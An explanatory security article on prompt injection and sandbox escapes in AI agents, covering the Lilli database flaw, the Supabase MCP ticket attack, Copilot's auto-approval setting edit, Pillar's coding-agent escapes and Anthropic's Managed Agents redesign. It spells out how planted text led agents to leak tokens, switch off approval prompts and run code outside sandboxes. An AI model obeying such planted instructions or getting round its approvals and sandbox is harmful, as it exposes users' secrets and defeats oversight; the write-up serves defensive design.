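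Sonrai does not call this a vulnerability, since AWS intends the interpreter to use S3 and cannot know which storage each customer needs. The advice is to use VPC mode and, if the code needs S3, to add a policy naming the storage areas it may use. The table combines results from Gebala's and Sonrai's tests, and its last row follows their recommendations.

| Network mode | Names the code can look up | Where it can connect | Remaining way out |
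|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Any | Anywhere | Any server |
| Sandbox, since April 2026 | AWS services | S3 | Storage that the attacker controls |
| VPC without a DNS firewall | Any | Services the customer permits | Name lookups |
| VPC with a DNS firewall and a storage policy | Names the customer permits | Services and storage areas the customer permits | Misuse of those permitted services |

### When an approved server contacts the attacker

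Egress control restricts where code can connect, but data sent to an allowed destination can still go further. Anthropic's Cowork had the same weakness as sandbox mode because the attacker was also a customer of the permitted service. An approved server can also act as a relay, as a shared package service did in OpenAI's test sandboxes.

In October 2026, the AI security company AIR found another relay in Vercel Sandbox, a product from the web-hosting company Vercel that runs untrusted code in microVMs. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, explains that Vercel's firewall runs on the host, where code in the microVM cannot change it. When the code opens an encrypted connection, the firewall compares the server name the code announces with the customer's list. It normally passes approved connections through without decrypting them.

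*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports how AIR got data past this check. Code in the sandbox sent an approved server a specially made digital certificate, a file that computers use to prove their identity. Processing the certificate caused the approved server to send a request containing the data to the attacker's server. The firewall allowed the sandbox's connection because it went only to an approved server.

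Vercel had already documented related limits in *Sandbox firewall*, updated in September. It warns that the domain name announced when a connection opens can differ from the one inside the encrypted request. If several sites share the same infrastructure, the request may reach a site the customer never approved. Customers can have the firewall decrypt and check requests to chosen domains. Vercel's strictest setting blocks domain name lookups as well as connections, but a policy that lists only IP addresses leaves lookups open. Vercel warns that code can use these lookups to send data out, as it could in AgentCore.

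AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called the certificate leak "very hard" to patch and said Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix it. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out. Vercel's firewall can also act as a credential broker, which protects keys from this kind of leak, but not the files and records the agent needs for its task.

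## How Lilli and a Supabase agent mixed control with the data they queried

Many AI applications keep the assistant's instructions in the same database as the records it searches. This lets developers change an instruction without releasing new software, but anyone who can write to the database may also be able to change how the assistant behaves. In March 2026 the security start-up CodeWall reported this arrangement in Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI assistant. In 2025 another security company, General Analysis, demonstrated a different weakness on Supabase, which hosts databases for app developers. A customer's support ticket led a coding agent to copy secrets from a private table to a place where the customer could read them.

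### From a search request to Lilli's instructions

McKinsey's consultants use its AI platform, Lilli, to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research, and send it more than 500,000 prompts a month. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how CodeWall set an autonomous agent to attack Lilli on 28 February 2026, without giving the agent a login.

The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where Lilli's server accepts requests. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of these saved users' searches to the database. Each search arrived in JSON, a text format that gives each value a field name. The server passed the values to the database as parameters but inserted the field names directly into the SQL text, which allowed SQL injection. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that parameters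 protect values but not the names of tables and columns. A program that takes such names from a request therefore has to check them against a fixed list.

The database's error messages repeated the field names, and over fifteen attempts they revealed enough about the query for the agent to retrieve live data. CodeWall reports that within two hours the agent could read and write the whole production database. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in tokens.

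By CodeWall's count, the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 57,000 user accounts and 728,000 files. It also found 3.68 million document excerpts that Lilli searched for its answers. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, the instructions that governed how it answered and what it refused. Because the flaw also let an attacker write to the database, a single command could have replaced those instructions. Lilli might then have given consultants altered financial advice, or included confidential information in text they would paste into clients' documents. CodeWall does not report changing any prompt.

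CodeWall reported "95 configs across 12 model types", a count that includes both prompts and model settings. Press reports often describe these as 95 writable system prompts.

### What outsiders could confirm

CodeWall alerted McKinsey on 1 March. By the end of the next day McKinsey had closed the open endpoints, taken a development system offline and blocked public access to the documentation. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the company fixed it "within hours". McKinsey and an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data. The statement does not mention the prompts. According to ig.technology, McKinsey also said that it stored the underlying files separately and that they were never at risk. CodeWall had said that the file names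 were themselves sensitive and that the records included direct download addresses.

Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, considers the flaw credible but its reported scale unproven. CodeWall published no attack text, screenshots or evidence of the database account's permissions. Its figures could be counts of records the agent retrieved, or row counts it inferred from the database's metadata. Kiledjian distinguishes between what an attacker could reach, what the agent accessed and what it verifiably copied out. CodeWall's figures mostly concern what could be reached, while McKinsey's denial concerns what was accessed, so both may be true.

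Two of CodeWall's other claims are open to doubt. Kiledjian finds the two-hour figure plausible but undocumented, noting that extracting data through this type of flaw is usually slow. CodeWall also wrote that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", but Kiledjian notes that this depends on whether the owner logs database changes and keeps old versions of its configuration. However, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended CodeWall's post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the description of the prompts, though this does not verify the row counts.

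D'Angelo and Kiledjian both describe the case as an ordinary application flaw with unusual consequences. McKinsey's repairs closed the entry point, but if the prompts are still in the same database, under the same account, another flaw of this kind would expose them again.

### A support ticket that instructed a coding agent

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises the Supabase demonstration, which did not require a flaw in how a program built its queries. A developer connects Cursor, a coding assistant, to a Supabase database through Supabase's MCP server. The database holds customers' support messages and a private table called integration_tokens.

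An attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions addressed to the coding agent. When the developer later asks the agent to list the latest tickets, the attacker's text enters the model's input along with the genuine complaints. The agent follows the instructions, reads the private table, and inserts the tokens stored there as a new message in the attacker's ticket. The attacker then opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

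The attacker's own account could not have read that table, but the agent could because it connected with Supabase's service_role. That account is exempt from row-level security, the database's rules about which rows each account may see. The attacker's request in the ticket therefore ran with the agent's greater access, which makes the agent another confused deputy. Willison calls the combination of properties that allows this attack the "lethal trifecta". It closely matches the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, and here a single MCP server supplied all of them.

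Supabase's September reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), accepts that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak, but adds that nobody had reported a real leak from a customer through MCP. It also objects that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced", though it grants that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. The objection is accurate but not very reassuring, because the rules the database enforced exempt the service_role.

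Supabase had already tried to make the model more resistant to commands inside query results. It wrapped the results in warnings not to follow them, tested the warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. Supabase says these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". Its main advice is never to connect agents to production data, and to use development databases or anonymised copies instead. It also recommends leaving manual approval of tool calls on, but expects users to tire of it.

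Supabase's server now has a read-only mode, a single-project mode, and switches for groups of tools. Supabase recommends the first two by default, but a developer who writes the connection address by hand can leave them out. Willison points out that read-only mode blocks the route used in the demonstration, because the agent can no longer add a message to the ticket. But the agent can still read the tokens and may have another tool that can send them somewhere.

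### Two failures that need different repairs

In Lilli, access to the data also gave access to the configuration, including the model's prompts. An attacker who could edit those prompts would not have needed to trick the model. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have followed the altered prompts.

In the Supabase demonstration, the developer's configuration did not change. The queried data directed the agent's actions, and the agent had more authority than the person who wrote that data. Moving the agent's prompts to another database would not have protected the tokens.

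An application can have both weaknesses. If an agent reads customers' tickets and can also write to the table that holds its own prompts, one malicious ticket could change its instructions for every later session. A database design for agents therefore has to keep the agent's configuration out of reach of its queries and limit what data a misled agent can query.

### Move configuration out of the query role's reach

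A database *role* is an account with a list of permissions, called grants. The role that runs the agent's queries should have no grants on the tables that store prompts, permissions or agent memory. Putting those tables in a separate schema, which is a named group of tables, can achieve this inside one database. A separate database with its own login is safer, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in the main application may gain a role with more permissions than the agent's.

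The same principle applies to the program around the agent. Lilli's vulnerable endpoint recorded searches. If it had used a database role that could only add rows to the search history, an attacker exploiting the flaw CodeWall described could have added bad rows to that history but would not have gained access to the chats or the prompts.

Prompts and permissions change rarely, so the harness only needs to read them when a session starts. People can change them through the same review and release process they use for code. Kiledjian recommends integrity checks, version history and monitoring for this layer, which would make an unauthorised change easier to find.

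Agent memory is harder to protect because it changes during ordinary work. The harness can write memory entries through a separate role and label each with the customer it came from, so that text from one customer's ticket does not appear in another's session. An entry may still be false or malicious, and the labels only limit which customers it can affect.

Some agents need to write to the database, for instance to save a summary table. *Safe data access*, a guide from Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, gives this work to a separate engineer agent with its own connection. That agent can read the source tables but write only to its own schema, while the analyst agent can only read. Agno suggests requiring human approval for irreversible writes but not for reads, so that people do not get used to approving everything.

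### Make the role read-only, and narrow

A read-only role can run SELECT, the SQL command that retrieves rows, but cannot add, change or delete anything. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into database queries, recommends such roles to limit damage from misuse and the agent's own failures.

The database should enforce this limit through grants. Anthropic designed its reference MCP server for PostgreSQL to be read-only, but Datadog Security Labs found a flaw that let the server execute arbitrary SQL statements. A read-only setting on the connection is not enough either, because it is only a default for the session, as Agno explains. Supabase's read-only mode is safer because it runs queries as a database user without permission to write.

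Read-only access can still be broad. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* lists pg_read_all_data, which can read every table. An agent with that role could not have posted the tokens in the attacker's ticket, but it could have shown them in its answer. A narrower role has SELECT only on the tables, and preferably the columns, that the task needs.

### Restrict the rows and columns

Grants determine whether a role may use a table, and *row-level security* determines which of its rows the role may use. The table's owner attaches a policy, a condition that the database tests on every row. Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares this to adding a WHERE clause, the part of a query that filters rows, to every query on the table. A query for all orders then returns only the orders that satisfy the policy, however the query is worded.

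According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, once a table's owner turns on row security, ordinary roles see no rows if the table has no policy. Superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always skip the policies, and the table's owner normally does too. The policies don't restrict an agent that connects through a role that skips them, which is how the Supabase demonstration could succeed on a database whose policies were correct.

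A *view* is a stored query that other queries can treat as a table. It can leave out columns, such as payment details, or show only part of a value. By default, PostgreSQL checks the view owner's permissions on the underlying table, so the agent's role needs access only to the view, not the table.

Under that default, a view usually skips the table's row policies because its owner does, so a developer who adds a view over a protected table may expose every row in the table. From PostgreSQL 15, the security_invoker option applies the policies of whoever runs the query. The caller then needs permission on the underlying columns, so the option doesn't suit a view meant to hide part of a column. Such a view must contain its own row filter.

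The filter needs protection as well. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* shows that a query can include a function that the database runs before the view's filter, and that function can reveal the hidden rows. The security_barrier option makes the filter run first, but it sometimes slows queries considerably. Someone who can write arbitrary queries may still learn a little about hidden rows from how long a query takes.

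### Let the harness choose the customer

A row policy depends on which customer the agent is serving. If the agent's tool accepts a customer number from the model, a planted sentence can make the model supply a different number, and the database will return the wrong customer's records even though the agent's role is authorised.

The harness can take the right number from the customer's login, attach it to each query, and offer the model a tool such as "get orders" with no field for a customer. The model can set a date range or an order status, but it can't specify another customer.

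This is simple when developers write the queries in advance, but harder when the model writes its own SQL. Developers often put the customer's number in a session setting that the row policy reads, but in PostgreSQL a query can normally change such a setting. An agent that writes SQL could then switch to another customer.

Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes a solution for AlloyDB, Google's PostgreSQL-compatible database. It uses a database view whose filter contains a placeholder for the user's identity, and the application supplies that value separately from the query. In one of Google's examples, an airline passenger asks where their bag is. The model can write any query over the luggage view, but the view returns only that passenger's bags. Google's documentation for a related tool, *alloydb-ai-nl*, recommends taking such values from the user's login or fixing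 them in advance, which keeps them hidden from the model.

### A support agent with five tables

The online shop from the earlier example might run a support agent on a database with five tables: customers, orders, ticket_messages, integration_tokens and agent_config. The agent_config table holds the agent's prompts, permissions and memory. In the unsafe version, the agent writes its own SQL and runs it through a role that can read and write all five tables and bypasses row-level security.

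In the safer version, the shop moves integration_tokens and agent_config to a separate database, for which the agent's role has no login. It then creates a new role in the main database and gives it these permissions:

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_reader LOGIN;

GRANT SELECT ON orders, ticket_messages TO support_reader;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY one_customer ON orders
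  FOR SELECT TO support_reader
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);

ALTER TABLE ticket_messages ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY one_customer ON ticket_messages
  FOR SELECT TO support_reader
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);

CREATE VIEW customer_card WITH (security_barrier) AS
  SELECT id, name, email FROM customers
  WHERE id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int;
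GRANT SELECT ON customer_card TO support_reader;
```

The role has no grant on the customers table, so it cannot read addresses or payment details. The shop's other programs will need their own policies for the two tables that now have row security.

Suppose customer 1042 opens a chat and asks about a late parcel.

1. The harness takes the number 1042 from the customer's login.
2. The model calls the "get orders" tool and asks for orders from the past month.
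3. The harness connects as support_reader, sets app.customer_id to 1042 and runs a query that the developers wrote, with the dates as parameters.
4. The database applies the row policy and returns only this customer's orders.
5. The model writes an answer, and the harness delivers it to the same chat.

If the harness doesn't set the number, the query fails instead of returning everyone's orders. If customer 1042 has planted instructions to fetch the tokens, the model may try to follow them, but no tool or grant gives it access to the tokens.

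| Table | What a hijacked agent could read before | Grant afterwards | What it could read afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| customers | Every customer's full record | SELECT on the customer_card view only | This customer's number, name and email |
| orders | Every order | SELECT, with a row policy | This customer's orders |
| ticket_messages | Every message | SELECT, with a row policy | This customer's messages |
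| integration_tokens | Every token | None | Nothing |
| agent_config | All prompts, permissions and memory | None | Only what the harness puts in the model's input |

The change also stops the agent from altering any of these tables, including its own instructions. The agent could still repeat its current prompt to the customer, because the model has to read it to work, so the shop should keep secrets out of the prompt.

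The row limit is weaker than the role's permissions. If the "get orders" tool had a flaw like Lilli's, injected SQL could change app.customer_id and read other customers' orders and messages. It still could not write to the tables or read the tokens and the configuration, because the role has no permission to do so. A shop could keep the row limit effective despite such a flaw by giving each customer a separate database role, but it would then have to manage thousands of roles.

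When an agent works for the shop's staff, the harness also needs to keep text in one ticket from influencing what the agent does with the others. This could happen in the Supabase demonstration because the developer asked for the latest tickets from all customers at once. The harness can instead start a fresh session for each ticket, with access only to that customer's rows.

### What the permitted rows can still do

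A customer can falsely write in a ticket that a supervisor has already approved a refund. The agent is supposed to read the ticket, and no database rule can be used to check whether the claim is true. If the agent has a refund tool, it may issue the refund.

A customer's rows can also contain text from other people. An order might include a note from an outside seller or a gift message from a stranger. Malicious text planted there could make the agent send the customer to a fraudulent website. If the agent could also send email, the text could make it forward the customer's details, which the row policy lets it read.

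Tighter limits also make the agent less useful. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that predefined queries require developers to predict all the data future tasks will need. It proposes controlling the flow of data instead, under a policy that unsanitised text should not enter the prompt. Supabase points developers who run their own models to CaMeL, a design that uses one model to read untrusted data and another to choose actions.

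Keeping such text out would limit how fully the agent could answer the shop's question about why returns rose in March. The agent couldn't answer it at all if it were limited to one customer's data, but the shop could give it a view that counts returns by product and month. Customers couldn't plant instructions in that view because it would contain no free text. The agent could then report that returns of one jacket had doubled, but not that buyers found it too small, unless the shop had also recorded their reasons as fixed categories.

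## How coding agents changed settings that programs outside the sandbox trusted

The agent in the Claude Code Action could read too much of its environment. Coding agents also write to their environment, because their job is to edit files. Some project files are settings that other programs act on. In 2025 researchers found that GitHub Copilot's agent could edit the setting that controlled whether it needed human approval. In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven findings about four other coding agents. In most of these cases the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file that an unrestricted program later ran.

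### The setting that switched off approvals

In agent mode, Copilot can edit files and run shell commands in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. VS Code asks the user to approve the riskier actions, but it also had an experimental setting that approved every action automatically. A settings file in the project folder could turn this setting on, and Copilot could write to that folder without the user's approval.

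Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security researcher's blog, describes how an attacker could use this:

1. The attacker plants instructions in a source file, web page or issue that Copilot will read.
2. The model follows them and adds the automatic-approval setting to the project's settings file.
3. VS Code applies the new setting immediately and stops asking for approval.
4. The agent runs the attacker's shell command on the developer's computer.

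The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux.

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that VS Code saved each edit to disk before showing it to the user with buttons to keep or undo it, so "keep" did nothing. A GitHub researcher tested the same weakness on the setting that holds the command for starting an MCP server. VS Code reloaded the setting and ran the new command before the researcher could review the change. VS Code saved edits immediately by design, because the agent works through several files step by step.

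Embrace The Red reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking the problem, which at least two other researchers had also found, and released a fix in August. The flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-53773 (MITRE, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2025), gives it a severity of 7.8 out of 10. The entry lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, although both published demonstrations used VS Code, a separate Microsoft program. A company that relied on the entry alone could have updated Visual Studio and overlooked VS Code.

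VS Code then added broader protections. By late August its agent could no longer edit files outside the project folder, but that rule doesn't protect settings files inside it. Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the notes for a release on 11 September, describes a further rule that makes the agent ask before it edits certain sensitive files. By default these include common system folders and files whose names begin with a dot, which often hold settings.

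*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents and also found one that kept its approval setting in a project file the agent could overwrite. The paper does not name the products, so this may be the same Copilot flaw.

### A file written inside and run outside

Pillar's findings concern Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and AI code editor, Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can run, what it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with the files it wrote. Most sandboxes restrict the first two, but let the agent change anything in the project folder on the assumption that this cannot affect the rest of the machine.

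One of the Cursor findings shows why the assumption fails. Python projects often contain their own copy of the interpreter, the program that runs Python code. When a developer opens a project, an extension bundled with Cursor looks for these interpreters and runs each one to check its version. The agent could replace the interpreter because it was a file in the project, and the extension would then run the replacement outside the sandbox.

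Lisichkin (2026) demonstrated this on macOS in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 3*. The agent wrote a substitute program, the extension ran it during its normal search, and the program acted with the developer's permissions. The agent had not broken any of the sandbox's rules, but it could now do everything the extension could. Lisichkin typed the malicious instructions into the chat, but notes that they could also reach the agent through a project's documentation or a comment in a third-party package.

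| Product | What went wrong | Failure mode, according to Pillar | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The sandbox's rules left open macOS features that could run code outside it | List of forbidden operations | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | The agent wrote a task that the editor later ran | Project settings that act as code | Google lowered the severity |
| Cursor | The agent wrote a hook that Cursor ran | Project settings that act as code | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0 |
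| Cursor | The agent replaced a Python interpreter that an extension ran | Project settings that act as code | Cursor fixed it |
| Cursor | The agent wrote Git settings that an extension acted on | Project settings that act as code | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | A Git command on the safe list could do more than display text | Commands judged safe by name | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty |
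| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could send requests to Docker | Privileged local services | Pillar lists it as fixed |

The pattern in which an agent writes a file inside the sandbox and a program outside runs it best fits the four findings about project settings. In the Docker case, the agent sends a request directly to a program outside the sandbox.

### Why the boundaries failed

Antigravity's Seatbelt sandbox on macOS allowed every operation except those on a list of forbidden ones. An operating system offers programs many services and ways to start other programs, and anything the developers forgot to list remained allowed. Cohen and colleagues call such a list "always one entry short". An agent makes the gaps easier to find because it can try another approach when one fails.

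In the clearest example of project settings acting as code, Cursor could run hooks from a settings file designed for Anthropic's Claude Code. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that a file written by the agent could make Cursor run a command whenever the agent finished a turn, without separate approval from the user. The command ran with the user's permissions. Embrace The Red had warned in 2025 that developers often use several agents on one project, and that one agent could overwrite another's settings.

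Developers have long used files like these to tell a computer how to build, test and launch a project. People used to write them, and colleagues reviewed the changes. Now an agent can write one in the middle of a task, and a program may act on it before anyone reviews it.

Protecting particular file names does not solve this. According to CVELogic's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), Cursor fixed a flaw in February 2026 that let a hijacked agent write settings for Git, the program that records a project's history. Git can run commands from those settings automatically. Pillar found a related flaw, which Cursor patched in the later version 3.0.0, that bypassed rules based on file paths because Git's directory does not need to have its usual name. Rules that protect the usual folder names for Python interpreters fail for the same reason, since the extension recognises an interpreter by the files around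 it and an attacker can pick a different folder name.

Codex CLI had a list of commands that the agent could run without approval. One was "git show", which normally displays a saved change. Codex checked only the command's name, but some Git options make an apparently harmless command write files or start other programs. Cohen and colleagues argue that a policy has to account for the exact arguments, the directory, the settings in force there and the possible side effects. That requires a detailed model of every program on the list, which is much harder to maintain than a list of names.

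Docker runs containers through a background service that has extensive privileges and takes requests from other programs through a local channel called a socket. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI restricted the agent's process but left this socket available. The agent could therefore have Docker run code for it outside the sandbox, which is known as a confused deputy attack. Developers' computers often run other privileged services, including build tools, local databases and programs that manage cloud accounts.

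### How the vendors responded

Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws specific to their products, and OpenAI paid a high-severity bounty. Google accepted the two Antigravity findings as valid but lowered their severity because it considered them difficult to exploit, since an attacker would have to deceive the developer or the developer would have to trust a project that contained planted instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* cites a Neowin report that Google did not patch the two flaws.

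Google is right that the attack needs several things to go wrong. The developer has to open and trust the project, and the model has to follow the planted text, which current models usually don't do. But developers routinely work on strangers' code, and a project they already trust can later acquire a malicious package. According to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025), Microsoft similarly judged exploitation of the Copilot flaw "less likely" and knew of no attacks, but it still rated the flaw "Important" and released a fix. It may be reasonable to take longer to fix a flaw that is hard to exploit, but users who rely on a feature called Secure Mode should at least know about it.

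Pillar has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product for developers' computers that records what an agent wrote, which unsandboxed program read it, and whether that program then ran something. In November 2026, Pillar announced that Vanta, a compliance-software company, would acquire it. The vendors' fixes confirm most of the flaws, so Pillar's commercial interest is more a reason to question its advice, which includes monitoring of the kind it sells.

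Other researchers have found the same problem. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* notes that the security company Cymulate had described a similar method earlier in 2026. In their Black Hat Asia talk *Bad Vibes*, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman (2026) counted 43 reports of file-access flaws across 15 products and another 13 reports of sandbox escapes. These totals cover what two researchers reported. They don't show which product is safest, because a product with few reports may have received less attention.

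### Deny by default

A sandbox that denies by default lets the agent do only what its designers have listed. If they forget something the agent needs, a legitimate command fails and the developer notices. An omission in an allow-by-default sandbox can stay open until an attacker or a researcher finds it. The same principle applies to local services, where Pillar recommends blocking access unless a task needs it.

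The drawback is that ordinary work fails more often. Building a program may involve compilers, temporary folders, package downloads and test databases. The list has to include all of them, and it differs from project to project. A developer whose tests need Docker has to either give the agent access to a powerful service or run those tests without the agent. A narrower service that can only start approved containers would help, but someone has to build and maintain it.

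### Settings the agent cannot write

The most direct protection against the Copilot flaw is to store the approval setting where the agent has no permission to write. In June, GitHub (2026) added a feature that lets organisations apply Copilot settings from a central file, even on computers they do not otherwise manage. This protects the settings only if the agent cannot change that file.

Other settings have to stay in the project because the whole team shares them, and editing them is often part of the agent's task. A developer who asks an agent to add a test suite probably also wants it to update the file that sets how the editor runs the tests. VS Code therefore asks the user to confirm the edit instead of forbidding it. The check now comes before the change, which fixes the mistake behind the "keep" button, but it still depends on the user recognising a dangerous line among many harmless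 ones.

Approval prompts also interrupt people, which many dislike. GitHub describes approving every tool call as tedious, which is why VS Code runs some tools automatically. By September 2025, VS Code's developers had observed users turning on a setting that automatically approved everything "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences". Some mistakenly believed they needed the setting to approve terminal commands automatically. The developers added a warning and renamed the setting, so that everyone who wanted it had to turn it on again.

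Users still wanted fewer approval prompts. GitHub (2026) described a February release that let users turn on automatic approval by typing "/yolo" in the chat, and suggested combining it with a sandbox for terminal commands. The sandbox limits what a hijacked agent can run directly, but Pillar's findings show that this is not enough if the agent can still write files that an extension runs outside the sandbox.

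### The same restrictions for helper programs

If the Python extension had run under the same restrictions as Cursor's agent, replacing the interpreter would have gained the attacker very little, because the substitute program would have run inside the sandbox, where the agent could already run code. This defence doesn't require anyone to predict which files are dangerous, so it covers helper programs researchers have not yet examined.

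Developers can come close to this by putting the whole working environment in a container or a virtual machine. VS Code can open a project inside a Docker container, and GitHub Codespaces provides a virtual machine in the cloud. GitHub recommends both, and Ashkenazi and Tsukerman also advise using a container or virtual machine for coding agents. If the container has access to the host's Docker socket, the agent could again get out through the privileged service.

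Helper programs are useful because they have access to the rest of the machine. They find tools the developer has already installed, use existing logins and connect to local services. If they run inside a container, the developer has to install or reconnect these, and each connection gives the agent access to more. Lisichkin suggests that Cursor could instead turn off the automatic search for interpreters, or stop the agent from creating the files that make up an interpreter. Without the search, developers would have to select an interpreter themselves. If the agent couldn't create those files, it couldn't set up a Python environment, which is a routine part of starting a project.

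A container also protects the machine only as long as the files stay inside it. If the developer later opens the same folder in an ordinary editor, or a colleague downloads the project, helper programs on their machine may run whatever the agent wrote.

### A record of which files the agent wrote

An editor could treat those files more cautiously if it tracked where they came from. VS Code's Workspace Trust feature opens an unfamiliar folder in a restricted mode until the user trusts it. In this mode, tasks do not run automatically and some settings have no effect. Copilot's chat is also disabled, so a developer who wants the agent's help has to trust the folder first. The agent then makes its changes in a folder the user has already trusted.

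Pillar recommends recording whether each file came from the user, the original project or the agent. A helper program could then run an interpreter that the developer installed but ask before running one that the agent created. The record would also help investigators find out how an attack happened.

Keeping such a record accurate is hard, because it has to cover files created by a script the agent wrote, as well as files written by a person in which the agent changed a single line. The record also won't stop an attack unless the helper programs check it. Pillar says a program on the developer's computer may pick up a new file microseconds after the agent writes it, so a monitoring tool that only logs events will report the attack after it has happened. If the helper programs wait for approval, developers will face more prompts, because most files in a project built largely by an agent will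 be marked as written or edited by the agent.

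## How Claude Managed Agents keeps the harness and credentials out of the sandbox

Putting a coding agent in a container protects the other programs on the developer's machine, but if the harness runs in the same container, the agent's code may be able to read the harness's keys. The first version of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, had this weakness. *Scaling Managed Agents*, published on 8 April 2026, explains how Anthropic moved the harness and the credentials out of the container.

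### One container for everything

In the first version, the session log, the harness, the credentials and the code that Claude wrote all shared one container. The agent could edit files directly, and Anthropic did not have to design connections between the parts. But a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment", and an attacker who obtained the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

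The design also lost the session if a container failed. Anthropic's engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same. To find the cause, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container, which often held a customer's data, so in practice engineers could not debug the problem. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside their private network had to either connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

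### Three parts and the calls between them

Anthropic split the service into a session, a harness and a sandbox. The session is an append-only log, which means that the harness can add events but not rewrite earlier ones. Anthropic calls Claude and its harness the "brain", and the sandboxes and tools the "hands". The parts communicate through a few calls:

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | The harness runs a tool, which may be a sandbox, and gets text back |
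| `provision({resources})` | Starts a new sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | The harness adds an event to the session log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
| `getSession(id)` | The new harness fetches the session's log |
| `getEvents()` | Reads a chosen stretch of the log |

Suppose the online shop's agent is drawing its chart of March returns when the sandbox fails. The harness catches the failure and reports it to Claude as a tool error. If Claude decides to retry, the service creates a new sandbox. If the harness crashes instead, a new harness starts, fetches the log and continues from the last event.

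Code in the sandbox receives commands and returns text. It has no access to the harness's memory or the session log, so it cannot switch off a policy or delete the record of what it did. It can still plant instructions in the text it returns.

### Why the first response came sooner

The redesign cut time to first token, the delay between a session accepting work and producing the first piece of its response. The median fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%.

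In the first version, every session, even one that never ran any code, had to wait for its container to start, copy the project and fetch any waiting events before the model could start. In the new version, the model starts as soon as the service has read the waiting events from the log, and the harness requests a container only if a tool call needs one. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the timing slightly differently, with the container starting while Claude reasons, but a session that runs no tools still skips the container.

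These percentages compare Anthropic's new design with its old one and cover only the wait for the first token. A session that has to run code immediately still needs a container. Even so, the result shows that stronger isolation does not always make a system slower, as is commonly assumed.

### Narrow tokens and unreachable tokens

If a token is never reachable from the sandbox, nobody has to predict what code there could do after stealing it. The obvious alternative is to give each token only a few permissions, but Anthropic objects that this relies on assumptions about what Claude cannot do with a limited token, and that such assumptions become less safe as models improve. People easily misjudge what limited permissions allow, as the interpreter permission in AgentCore's default role showed.

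Narrow permissions still matter, because an agent can misuse a token it cannot read. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, the developer hi120ki gives the example of a Slack token that can both read channels and post messages. Anthropic's vault keeps the token secret but cannot make it read-only, so the customer has to limit its permissions when creating it.

### Access built into the project, and tokens in a vault

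Anthropic used two arrangements to keep tokens away from generated code. For Git, the service uses the repository's token to copy the project when the sandbox starts, then adds the token to the copy's link to the original repository. The agent can then fetch and upload changes without handling the token.

It is unclear how well this hides the token from other code in the sandbox. If a token is part of the link's address, Git normally stores it as plain text in the project's settings, and attackers in the GitHub Actions tests described earlier took a token from such a settings file. According to Anthropic's June account, tokens for GitHub repositories are in a vault and a proxy fetches them when needed, which would prevent other code in the sandbox from reading them this way.

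The vault is the other arrangement. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains how it works for MCP servers. If the shop's agent needs to read a Slack channel, the steps are:

1. The shop stores its Slack token in a vault, together with the address of Slack's MCP server. The vault's API accepts secrets but never returns them.
2. The shop's application names that vault when it starts the session.
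3. Claude requests a Slack tool, and the call goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session.
4. The proxy finds the credential that matches the server's address, adds it to the request and contacts Slack.
5. Slack's answer comes back to Claude. Neither the sandbox nor the harness has seen the Slack token.

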